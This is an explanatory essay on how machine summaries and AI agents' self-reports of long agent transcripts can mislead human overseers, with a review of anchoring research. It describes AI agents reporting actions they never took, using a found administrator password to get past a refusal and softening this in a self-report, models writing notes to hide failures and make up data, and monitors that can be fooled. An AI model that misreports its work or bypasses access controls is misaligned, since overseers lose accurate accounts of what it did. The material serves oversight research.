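# Can machine summaries of AI agent transcripts distort the judgment of human overseers?

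## Why do reviewers read machine summaries of what an AI agent did?

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a model that has access to a set of tools in some environment and can perform actions with them. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a database. Given a task, the language model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the last action. The software around the agent records each run in a transcript. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. AISI is a government research organisation that tests advanced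 models.

Transcripts matter because reviewers have to judge what agents did. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three occasions for this: audits before a model's release, monitoring while it is in use, and investigations after an incident. A final score or finished work gives them little information because it hides the strategies an agent dropped, the mistakes it recovered from and any attempt to game the test. AISI also points out that transcripts can show whether a model misreports its progress or omits important information, and reviewers could not learn that from the model's own report.

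But few reviewers can read a long transcript in full, so many read a summary instead. A second model, the summariser, may write the summary, or the agent may write its own, called a self-report. Anyone who relies on either has reason to ask whether it changes what reviewers believe happened.

### How long a transcript is

A single transcript can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models process, and in English each averages about three quarters of a word. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a transcript of 300,000 tokens would take about 15 hours to read, or about two working days.

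The largest runs are far longer. Pilditch and colleagues, most of them at AISI, describe one in which an agent had to do a piece of machine-learning research. It received a brief drawn from a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers, and had to produce a manuscript of its own on the same problem. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the company Anthropic. A main agent, the orchestrator, split up the work and launched sub-agents 79 times. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls and received 57 messages from a human operator, who helped with practical problems and stayed out of the research. The whole evaluation generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the work of the sub-agents. The reading time follows directly:

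- 13,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 9,750,000 words
- 9,750,000 words ÷ 250 words a minute = 39,000 minutes, or 650 hours

That is sixteen 40-hour working weeks for one run. The estimate is rough, because code and log lines do not read at the speed of prose and a practised reviewer would skim many of them. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the number of newly produced tokens as 14.5 million, which would take 725 hours to read. A reviewer who skipped the sub-agents and read only the orchestrator's 11% would still need about 70 hours and would miss most of the work.

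Agents also produce more than people can easily read in everyday work, outside the large tests run by research laboratories. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published of its own workforce in October 2026, found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses the study's figures by department, which assume the same 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours to read a week's output, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43. Engineering and research staff would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

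Anthropic uses its own agents more heavily than most companies do, so these numbers are probably near the top of the present range. Its employees are also under pressure to read less. By August, the interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person's input. While an employee reads one agent's transcript, other agents sit idle. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents instead of reading what each one wrote.

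### Where a summary comes in

The easiest summary to get is the agent's self-report. Most agents end a run with a message about what they did, and for everyday work that message may be all that anyone reads. Its obvious weakness is that the agent under review wrote it. OpenAI's model o3, for example, tended to describe actions it had never taken. The research organisation Transluce investigated this behaviour and lists it among the case studies in its *Welcome to Docent*.

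A less obvious weakness of self-reports is that the agent may no longer have the full record of its work when it writes them. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the surrounding software periodically replaces older parts of the record with a condensed version, a step called compaction. The orchestrator in the research run went through eight compactions. A self-report at the end of such a run is based in part on text that has been condensed several times, and also on sub-agents' reports where they did the work. The agent could therefore get the early steps wrong without intending to mislead.

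Reviewers also use summaries for triage, to find the few cases that deserve a person's time among a large volume of activity. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described Anthropic's system for this in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* in February 2025. Anthropic had given Claude the ability to operate a computer and wanted to catch misuse that shows only in aggregate. For example, a request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from someone running a fraudulent click farm. The system first compresses each exchange between user and model, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens on the user's intent and any real-world results. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, typically all from one user, and adds an analysis of possible harms and citations to representative exchanges. The system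 uses a harm rating to choose which cases go to a human.

In that human review, the reviewer read the top-level summary first. If it seemed to show a breach of the rules, the reviewer opened the exchanges it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample was a sensible precaution, because the summariser had picked the citations, but the reviewer drew it only after the summary had raised a suspicion. In the workflow as Sumers and colleagues describe it, a summary that made harmful use look harmless would have given the reviewer no reason to open any exchanges. The team did check summaries of single exchanges against the originals, with good results. It also withheld the exact prompt from publication to make the summariser harder to attack, since the people being monitored write part of the text it reads.

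An incident report is also a summary, whoever writes it, and it may condense many runs. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs of a single challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The report opens with this finding, as incident reports usually do, so readers learn the outcome before the steps that led to it.

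### Tools that label and search transcripts

A newer class of software falls between the self-report and the incident report. It uses models to sort a transcript so that a person can navigate it. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, is one of the best documented examples.

A Transect user first writes a configuration, called a Spec, for a family of similar evaluations. The Spec gives the background of the task and defines a fixed list of activities. The software then works in five stages. It reads in the transcript and numbers the agent's outputs, so that all later results share one timeline of turns. It selects the attempts the user wants to study, runs programs called scanners over them, and stores the results in tables. Finally, it produces an interactive report in which each label or event links back to the turns it came from.

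There are two kinds of scanner, and readers of the report have reason to trust them differently. Structural scanners copy facts already recorded in the transcript, such as an operator's message, a compaction or the number of tokens in a turn. They don't use a model, so their entries should be wrong only if the log is incomplete or the program has a bug. Judged scanners send passages to a model, which classifies what the agent was doing. An entry such as "debugging" or "hypothesising" is therefore a model's interpretation, even though it appears on the same timeline as the recorded facts.

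For the research run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs before and after it for context, and the report shows the most frequent label. All five rounds agreed on the research activity for 474 outputs (81.7%). Pilditch and colleagues note that this agreement measures the labels' stability, not their correctness, and that testing correctness would require labels from human experts. This is especially important here because the judge was the same model that had done the work, so a blind spot shared by agent and judge would produce five identical wrong labels.

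According to the labels, the run began with a long stretch of sorting out permissions and tools. Self-review and writing the manuscript took up about three quarters of the new tokens, while the category for thinking up solutions took some 22,000 out of 14.5 million. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". A reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had hardly any ideas of its own, and that may be true. Pilditch and colleagues offer another possible explanation: each output could carry only one label, so the scanner may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. They call a missing label weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

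The report's labels on sub-agents also need care, because they describe what the orchestrator asked the sub-agents to do, which may differ from what they did. When the team traced which agents had read files that other agents had written, it found 922 such records and could assign no clear purpose to 558 of them. The paper states these limits, and the links let a reviewer check any label against its source. In *Transect* (2026), which announced the tool, AISI asks reviewers to make these checks because the models' judgments "can be wrong or misleading". But reviewers won't check every label in a report with 580 outputs and two bands of labels.

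Transect runs on top of Inspect Scout, a more general toolkit that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. Scout users write their own scanners, which either call a model or search for fixed patterns, and run them over thousands of transcripts. They typically look for faults in the test set-up, refusals, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* also describes a function for checking a scanner's results against human-labelled examples. The Transect case lacks evidence from this kind of check.

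*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) presents Transluce's Docent as a way to find an agent's weaknesses and unexpected behaviours in minutes. Docent summarises, groups and searches transcripts. A later addition, described in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, lets a user ask a plain-language question about a whole collection of runs and receive a written answer that cites the runs behind each claim. This comes closer than Transect to a summary in the everyday sense, because the user gets a connected account with a conclusion.

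Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents analysing other agents' behaviour may parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions, or cherry-pick examples and present a misleading narrative, and that none of these problems are visible in the finished product. It proposes setting out every step of the analysis where a person can inspect it. Citations alone would not be enough, because a reader can confirm that each cited run contains what the report claims and still not know which runs the analysis left out.

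### An invented example

An imaginary case helps to show how much room there is between accounts of the same run. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its database to a new server, and the run takes 400 steps. At step 212 the server refuses the agent access to some of the tables. At step 230 the agent gets in with an administrator password that it has found in a file. At step 355 it deletes the table of customer orders by mistake. At step 380 it restores the table from a backup, with two hours of records missing. The agent then closes the run with a self-report:

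> The migration is complete and all tables are on the new server. A permissions issue came up partway through, and I resolved it using existing credentials. One table needed to be restored from backup; a small number of recent records may have to be re-entered.

A colleague who has heard complaints from customers asks a summariser what went wrong, and receives this:

> An AI agent deleted the company's orders table, and two hours of customer orders are gone. The agent had earlier been refused access and used an administrator password to get around the refusal. After the deletion, it restored the table from a backup that lacked the most recent orders.

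A third account is a plain timeline:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent receives the instruction to move the database |
| 212 | The server refuses the agent access to the billing tables |
| 230 | The agent logs in with an administrator password found in a configuration file |
| 355 | The agent deletes the orders table |
| 380 | The agent restores the orders table from a backup; two hours of records are missing |
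| 400 | The agent writes its self-report |

None of the three accounts contains a plainly false sentence. But the self-report uses "existing credentials" to describe an administrator's password that nobody had given the agent, and it calls the refusal at step 212 an "issue". A busy reviewer would probably close the file. The second account includes all the main events but puts the lost orders first, so readers already know how the run ended when they reach the password. It also suggests that the password led to the loss. The example doesn't settle whether it did, because the refusal concerned the billing tables, and the agent's ordinary account may have had the right to delete the orders table all along.

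The timeline is the most neutral of the three, but it still covers only six of the 400 steps. It skips steps 213 to 229, in which the agent may have asked for permission and got no answer, or may have searched for a password. A reviewer deciding whether the agent acted acceptably at step 230 would want to read those seventeen steps before almost anything else.

A summary could lead that reviewer to a wrong verdict in four ways. It may contain false statements, omissions or wording so soft that the reader misses the point, and a reviewer who never opens the transcript will accept these errors. Anchoring, the pull of the first figure or account on later judgment, may keep a reviewer who has read about a "permissions issue" from seeing anything worse at step 230, even with the transcript open. The summary may also change the reviewer's memory, so that someone who studied the transcript on Monday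 and read the self-report on Thursday later recalls a routine login. Finally, knowing the outcome may make the loss at step 355 seem foreseeable from step 230, or make the use of the password look worse than it would have in a run that ended well.

Anyone with enough time can count the errors in a summary by checking it against the transcript. But anchoring, altered memory and knowledge of the outcome can affect a reader's judgment even when every word of the summary is true. Psychologists have studied all three effects for decades with other material. No published experiment appears to have tested them on people who review agent transcripts, so any claim about how they affect these reviewers is currently an inference from other settings.

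## What do machine summaries leave out, add or soften?

In the invented database migration described earlier, the agent used an administrator password it had found to get past a refusal, and later deleted the orders table by mistake and had to restore it. Each sentence in the table below might appear in a summary of that run, and each would be misleading in a different way.

| Error | Sentence in a summary | What is wrong with it |
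|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The agent moved the database and restored one table from a backup." | The refusal and the password are missing |
| Invention | "An administrator approved the extra access." | Nobody gave the agent the password |
| Softened wording | "The agent resolved a permissions issue using existing credentials." | A refusal has become an "issue", and an administrator's password has become "credentials" |
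| Lost order | "The agent deleted a table, used an administrator password and restored the table." | The login came 125 steps before the deletion, but here it looks like part of the repair |
| Supplied cause or motive | "To save time, the agent used an administrator password, which led to the loss of the orders table." | The transcript contains no such motive and leaves the cause open |
| Overgeneralisation | "The agent gets around access controls when they block its work." | One login has become a habit |

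Someone who checked these sentences one at a time would reject the invented approval and probably question the motive, but several of the others would pass. Those sentences mislead because readers of a short text reasonably assume that the writer mentioned whatever mattered, told events in the order they happened, and put two events in one sentence because they were connected. For example, "existing credentials" is accurate because the password did exist, but most readers will take it to mean credentials that the agent was entitled to use.

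Omissions are also the errors that take the most work to find. To check a sentence in a summary, a reviewer reads the relevant step in the transcript. When something is omitted, there is no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to read the full transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A study that counts only false sentences doesn't count omissions either, so it will miss much of what can go wrong.

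### Measurements on calls, articles and agent runs

Customer-service calls resemble agent transcripts in that they run turn by turn, one party is doing a job, and a supervisor may later judge that person's work from a summary. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarise 2,500 real calls and measured the summaries on 15 dimensions, including sentiment, urgency, staff actions and the order of events. Their method, BlindSpot, relies mostly on GPT-4o, which labels every turn of a call and then every claim in the summary. In a validation test, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 93.7% of the time.

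BlindSpot produces two figures. Coverage is the percentage of the labels found in a call that also turn up in its summary. The fidelity gap measures whether the proportions have changed:

gap = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

Here P(c) is the share of the call's turns with label c, and Q(c) is the share of the summary's claims with that label. Suppose 60% of a caller's turns are neutral, 20% positive and 20% negative, while the summary's claims are 50% neutral, 10% positive and 40% negative. The differences are 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum gives a gap of 0.20. This is close to the average sentiment gap across the 20 models, 0.193, and all the models overrepresented negative sentiment. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues illustrate this with a call in which the customer was partly unhappy and partly pleased with the solution. The summary is correct and complete, but it overstates the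 unhappiness and describes the pleasure in neutral terms.

Average coverage was about 98% for who spoke and for which part of the call a claim came from. It was only 67% for staff actions, 62% for repetition and 54% for named details such as case numbers and product names. The paper describes the last figure as the loss of nearly half of all named entities, but its formula counts kinds of detail rather than individual details. A summary that keeps one case number out of five gets full credit for case numbers, so the share of individual details lost could be quite different. For someone judging an agent, the 67% is probably the most worrying figure, because it means that summaries omitted, on average, a third of the kinds of action staff took.

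The average summary in the audit was about 24 times shorter than its call, and models that compressed more tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.72) and lower coverage (−0.62). Agent transcripts need far stronger compression. A 500-word summary of a 300,000-token transcript is about 450 times shorter than its source, and for the 13-million-token research run the factor would be nearly 20,000. The models in the audit compressed calls by factors of only 11 to 41, so the results don't show how much a summary loses at 450, though the losses are unlikely to be smaller.

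These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The study used five collections of texts that already had human-written summaries, including very long documents, groups of related documents and texts in many languages. For each source, three crowd workers ranked the human summary and the five machine summaries without knowing which was which. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than machine summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT's and Claude's scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence. This is awkward for reviewers, who can see at once how well a summary reads but have to open the transcript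 to check how faithful it is.

Liu and colleagues also ran four automated fact-checking methods, which compared the summaries' claims with outside knowledge. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries. When the team accepted only claims found in the source, human summaries fell below the models' average on one collection, a set of science news in which the writers could add their own explanations, but stayed above it on the other four. This stricter test suits agent transcripts better, since a summary of a run shouldn't include events from outside it. Few organisations can pay someone to read the transcripts, so human summaries are rarely an option for reviewers, but the results show that a difficult text can be summarised faithfully and that the models of early 2026 often failed to do so.

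The two studies seem to disagree about whether models preserve the order of events. BlindSpot's largest gap by far, 0.729, was for chronology, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models often rearrange what happened. Liu and colleagues found that models followed the order of the source more closely than people did. Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured order. BlindSpot compares the order in a summary with an ideal label rather than with the mix of labels found in the call, so its 0.729 isn't comparable with the other gaps. Liu and colleagues measured how closely a summary follows the order of a document, which may differ from the order of events. The newer models may also be better. Whether summaries of agent transcripts preserve the order of events is still an open question, but a reviewer can settle it for any one summary by asking for step numbers.

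The evidence on overgeneralisation is firmer. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Models tended to drop details that limit a finding, such as who took part in a study. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, this odds ratio would imply that about 35% of machine summaries did, which is 3.5 times as many rather than 4.85. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest tested came out in early 2025. In a summary of an agent transcript, the same kind of overgeneralisation would turn "the agent ran three tests and they passed" into "the tests pass".

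Softened or slanted wording is harder to count because experts disagree about it. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for framing in news summaries by 27 models. They define framing as selective emphasis and omission that shape how readers interpret events, and they used automated labels calibrated against 320 examples labelled by experts. The models' summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones, especially on science and public health. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) treats changes in framing as a possible source of bias in readers, and cites earlier work in which experts accepted language models' suggestions without much revision.

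Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, studied transcripts of agents that answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. A human annotator went through a sample of the runs and recorded, step by step, which parts of the task the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had for each. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then produced the same kind of record in two ways. In the first, it read the whole transcript and wrote the complete record in one go. In the second, it worked one step at a time, and a program discarded every entry that didn't cite a supporting passage.

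The score was the share of the annotator's entries that the model's record got right. On runs by one common type of agent, the step-by-step method scored 0.904 and the single-pass method 0.075. Length alone didn't explain the difference, since for runs of ten steps or fewer the scores were 0.902 and 0.116. The single-pass score doesn't mean that more than 90% of an ordinary summary would be false, because Vineis and colleagues counted an entry as wrong for any discrepancy, even a wrong pointer to the evidence. They also had only 11 or 12 runs of this type. They designed both the metric and the step-by-step method, which scored 0.644 on runs from another collection, whose transcripts don't show the tool calls explicitly. Still, both methods used the same model, so the way a summariser works through a transcript can matter a great deal.

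In the single-pass method, Vineis and colleagues asked the model to write a plain-language explanation directly from each of 548 transcripts and allowed 20 attempts. The model produced nothing for 99 of them (18.1%), in some cases because the transcript was too long for their free account to process.

### Summaries in asylum cases

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers have both the summary and the transcript when they decide a claim, much as a reviewer of an AI agent would. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group that wants the ministry to suspend the tool, gathered documents about it through parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October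 2026, identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o and says the ministry rolled the tool out to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the 2024 pilot. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with the remaining summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Assessors then examined a sample of decisions and approved similar proportions from the pilot group and a comparison group without the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

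That conclusion applies only to acceptable summaries, because the specialists had taken out the faulty ones. We can't tell from the pilot what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad summary. Another much-repeated figure, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people. According to the evaluation, the summaries also lacked references to where in the transcript their information came from. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said that without them they lost much of the time they might have saved.

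*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate at this first check would be between 17% and 28%. Of 56 summaries that went on to a second review, 30 failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's estimate that the ministry handled about 70,000 cases in the same four months as these checks. On that estimate, the specialists checked only about three summaries in every thousand.

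The 22% and the pilot's 9% rest on different tests, so comparing them doesn't establish Open Rights Group's conclusion that the tool did worse in real use, although it may have. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. According to the Home Office's description, which Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case or give it a score of 2 or lower for consistency. Relevance, one of the five criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A summary could therefore omit the main reason a claimant fears going home and still pass if the rest was accurate and helpful, so the 22% is a poor measure of omissions.

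Sources also disagree about whether caseworkers would notice errors. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that the summary is only an aid. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against the original material. Both can be true, because someone can read an entire transcript and never compare it with the summary. Illingworth goes further and argues that the 23 minutes saved are reading time, so caseworkers save them only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. Caseworkers in the pilot gave a more innocent explanation, which was that the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Illingworth also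 found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven messages in four months. If 22% of about 70,000 summaries were faulty, there would have been some 15,000 to report. People rarely use such inboxes, so the seven messages don't prove that caseworkers overlooked the errors, but they do show that the ministry can't rely on the inbox to find them.

### Can another model check the summary?

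An organisation with too many transcripts to read will also have too many summaries to check by hand, so it may ask a second model to grade them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine models as judges. Each judge read an article and two summaries of about 100 words, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better summary. Because judges often favour whichever text comes first or last, the team ran every comparison in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same. The judges rarely chose the human summary. With one exception, they chose the machine summary more often when its wording overlapped less with the human one.

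Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When their five large models acted as judges, excluding each model's verdict on its own work, the human summaries won 70% to 95% of the comparisons. Model size is one likely reason for the difference, as the judges in the study by Fang and colleagues had only about 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Fang and colleagues also asked their judges only for the best summary, whereas Liu and colleagues had theirs score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately before ranking. Fang and colleagues had no independent verdict on which summary was better, so some of their judges' choices may have been right. Together, the two studies suggest that a small model with a vague instruction is a poor judge and that a large one with a detailed scoring guide can come close to human opinion.

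Even a large model's scores may not reflect how distorted a summary is. In the BlindSpot audit, a model judge gave the 20 models' summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5. It gave one of its highest scores, 4.85, to a model with one of the worst results for the order of events. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that warned nine of the models about the biases found in the audit. Coverage rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the fidelity gap shrank for eight of the nine models, but the judge gave all nine lower scores than before. Most of the improved summaries were longer, which may have lowered their scores, but an organisation that chose its summariser by such scores would have picked the more distorted version.

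Omissions are harder to catch in summaries of agent transcripts because the transcripts are long. To notice an omission, a judge must process the whole transcript and recognise what was important in it, which is the same task the summariser failed at. Vineis and colleagues used human annotators to judge how faithfully their records matched the transcripts, because they did not think a model would be reliable on long and complex ones.

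### When the agent writes the account

The summarisers discussed so far took no part in the work they described. When an agent reports on its own work, a false sentence raises the question of whether the agent made a mistake or deceived its reader. In the ordinary sense, an author deceives by writing something they know is false in order to make the reader believe it. Reviewers can seldom establish that knowledge or that intent from the self-report alone. For example, OpenAI's o3 described actions it had never taken, but that alone doesn't show what the model represented internally at the time.

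Training can make models' self-reports more flattering without any plan to deceive. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, strengthening whatever produced the highly rated answers. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that after such training, people with limited time accepted the models' wrong answers more often, although the models had not become better at the tasks. Those models are now old, and they answered questions and wrote programs instead of reporting on their own runs. But training an agent on a busy person's approval of its final message creates the same incentive.

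In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured errors in the summaries that agents write for themselves during compaction, where there is no audience to please. Chu built artificial office and coding tasks with a ledger of what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do, and checked the summaries against it. A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read the flagged ones. On new tasks, the copies confirmed false restrictions, such as an approval requirement that didn't exist, in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. If the copies judged correctly, the true rates are at least this high, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag.

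Of the 42 false permissions on the test tasks, 18 could be traced to an approval that someone had later withdrawn, and 21 to a casual remark by a person without authority to approve anything. In one run, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the agent's summary recorded that he had approved it on condition that a maintenance window was open. When Chu restarted the agent from summaries containing false permissions, it took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. It did so in 7 of 120 when neutral filler replaced the false permission, and never when it had the full history. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu combined these figures after seeing the results, and a later set of runs gave a smaller difference, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48.

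These appear to be honest mistakes, since false restrictions outnumbered false permissions and the agent gains nothing from a false restriction. Many seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had speculated in its reasoning that the action might need approval, and the summary stated this as a rule. The instructions had said vaguely, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced that sentence with one explaining where such requirements come from, false restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

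A reviewer may still receive the consequences as fact. Suppose the agent in the database migration had been given permission to use the password, the permission had then been withdrawn, and the software had condensed the record before the run ended, leaving out the withdrawal. The agent would write its last message from those notes and would report in good faith, but wrongly, that its login was approved. The risk also grows with the length of the run. If each condensation carried an independent 1.3% risk of a false permission, eight of them, as in the research run, would carry about a 10% risk of at least one. Chu's models were small, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, and the rate for leading models could be higher or lower.

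Chu reports that OpenAI found some models in training had written summaries for their own later use that contained instructions to hide failures and to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of these summaries for one model and 0.27% for another, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later training. Because the figures cover models' notes to themselves during training, they aren't rates of deceptive reports to users. They do show that a developer can detect at least some attempts at concealment in those notes.

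A separate summariser prevents the agent from presenting its own work, but a summariser from the same model family may share the agent's blind spots, like the judge that labelled the research run. Chu's study provides indirect evidence of this risk. Two copies of Claude agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.82 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Chu then read 60 of the same summaries without AI tools and agreed with the copies at only 0.38, having found 12 unsupported claims that they had not confirmed. A second person, who read 30 of the summaries, agreed with Chu at 0.81 and with the copies at 0.62. The human readers could have been too strict, and Chu knew the hypotheses. But agreement between two copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checkers, so an organisation that uses the same model family to check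 both the agent's work and its summary should give that agreement less weight.

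## Does the first account a reviewer reads anchor the verdict?

Reading a summary first gives a reviewer a view of the run before they open the transcript. Anchoring may then keep their verdict close to that view, even though they could in principle use the transcript to correct any error in the summary.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked for their own estimates. According to *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation*, people who saw the wheel stop at 65 estimated around 45%, while those who saw it stop at 10 gave far lower estimates, even though the number gave them no information about the United Nations.

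Jacowitz and Kahneman found a similar bias when they mentioned a number that was much too low (100) or much too high (50,000) and then asked people how many babies are born in the United States each day. *Ok Google*, a study of voice assistants as research tools, notes that Many Labs 1, a large replication project, found the effect again. The basic result is therefore solid for numerical estimates, but the classic experiments are a less certain guide to a reviewer's verdict, which is usually a category such as acceptable or unacceptable.

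### Why the first account has a pull

One explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible answer and stop too soon. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes a multiplication task that Tversky and Kahneman used to support this explanation. One group estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another estimated 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. Both products equal 40,320, but people give larger estimates for the descending version. Someone in a hurry might multiply the first four numbers and guess the rest, starting from 1,680 in the descending version and 24 in the ascending one.

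The other explanation is selective recall, which researchers call "selective accessibility". To judge whether the true value could equal the anchor, people imagine that it does, and this brings to mind facts that fit. Someone who has just considered whether the African share could be 65% may think of a long list of African countries. When the person then makes an estimate, those facts come to mind more easily than facts that suggest a lower share.

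Both explanations may be right, and *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* treats deliberate adjustment and automatic association as separate routes to the same bias. More time and effort should help if the problem is insufficient adjustment, but if it is selective recall, thinking harder about the same evidence may not help much, because the reviewer needs a different kind of evidence.

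A summary can affect which evidence a reviewer reads, as well as how much weight each piece gets, so it can do more than a numerical anchor. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* points out that anchors can be text as well as figures, and a text also gives its reader names for events and a list of the ones that seem to matter. People who estimated the number of African countries relied on what they already knew, but a reviewer has to find the evidence in a transcript of hundreds of steps, and the summary is the natural guide to where to look. Asylum caseworkers in the Home Office's pilot described this use when they said they learned from the summary what the claim was about.

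### Professionals are not immune

Experiments with judges suggest that expertise doesn't protect people from anchoring, which matters because reviewers are often experts. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes one experiment in which judges read about a serious personal injury suit and estimated the compensation they would award. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 from judges who never saw the motion.

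Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler found in 2001 that judges' sentences tend to follow the sentence the prosecutor demands. According to *The debiasing paradox*, this happens even when experienced judges consciously dismiss the demand as partisan, and in a later experiment a roll of the dice also shifted sentences. Researchers disagree about how much an anchor's relevance matters. The Brazilian study repeats the view that random anchors can be as influential as informative ones, but a meta-analysis of 45 experiments on legal decisions, cited in *The debiasing paradox*, found larger effects for relevant anchors. The meta-analysis is the better evidence, and a summary of the run under review is a highly relevant anchor. Some of a relevant anchor's extra influence is reasonable, because a summary usually contains real information about the run and a reviewer would be wrong to ignore it.

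Experts may also be less likely to admit that an anchor influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

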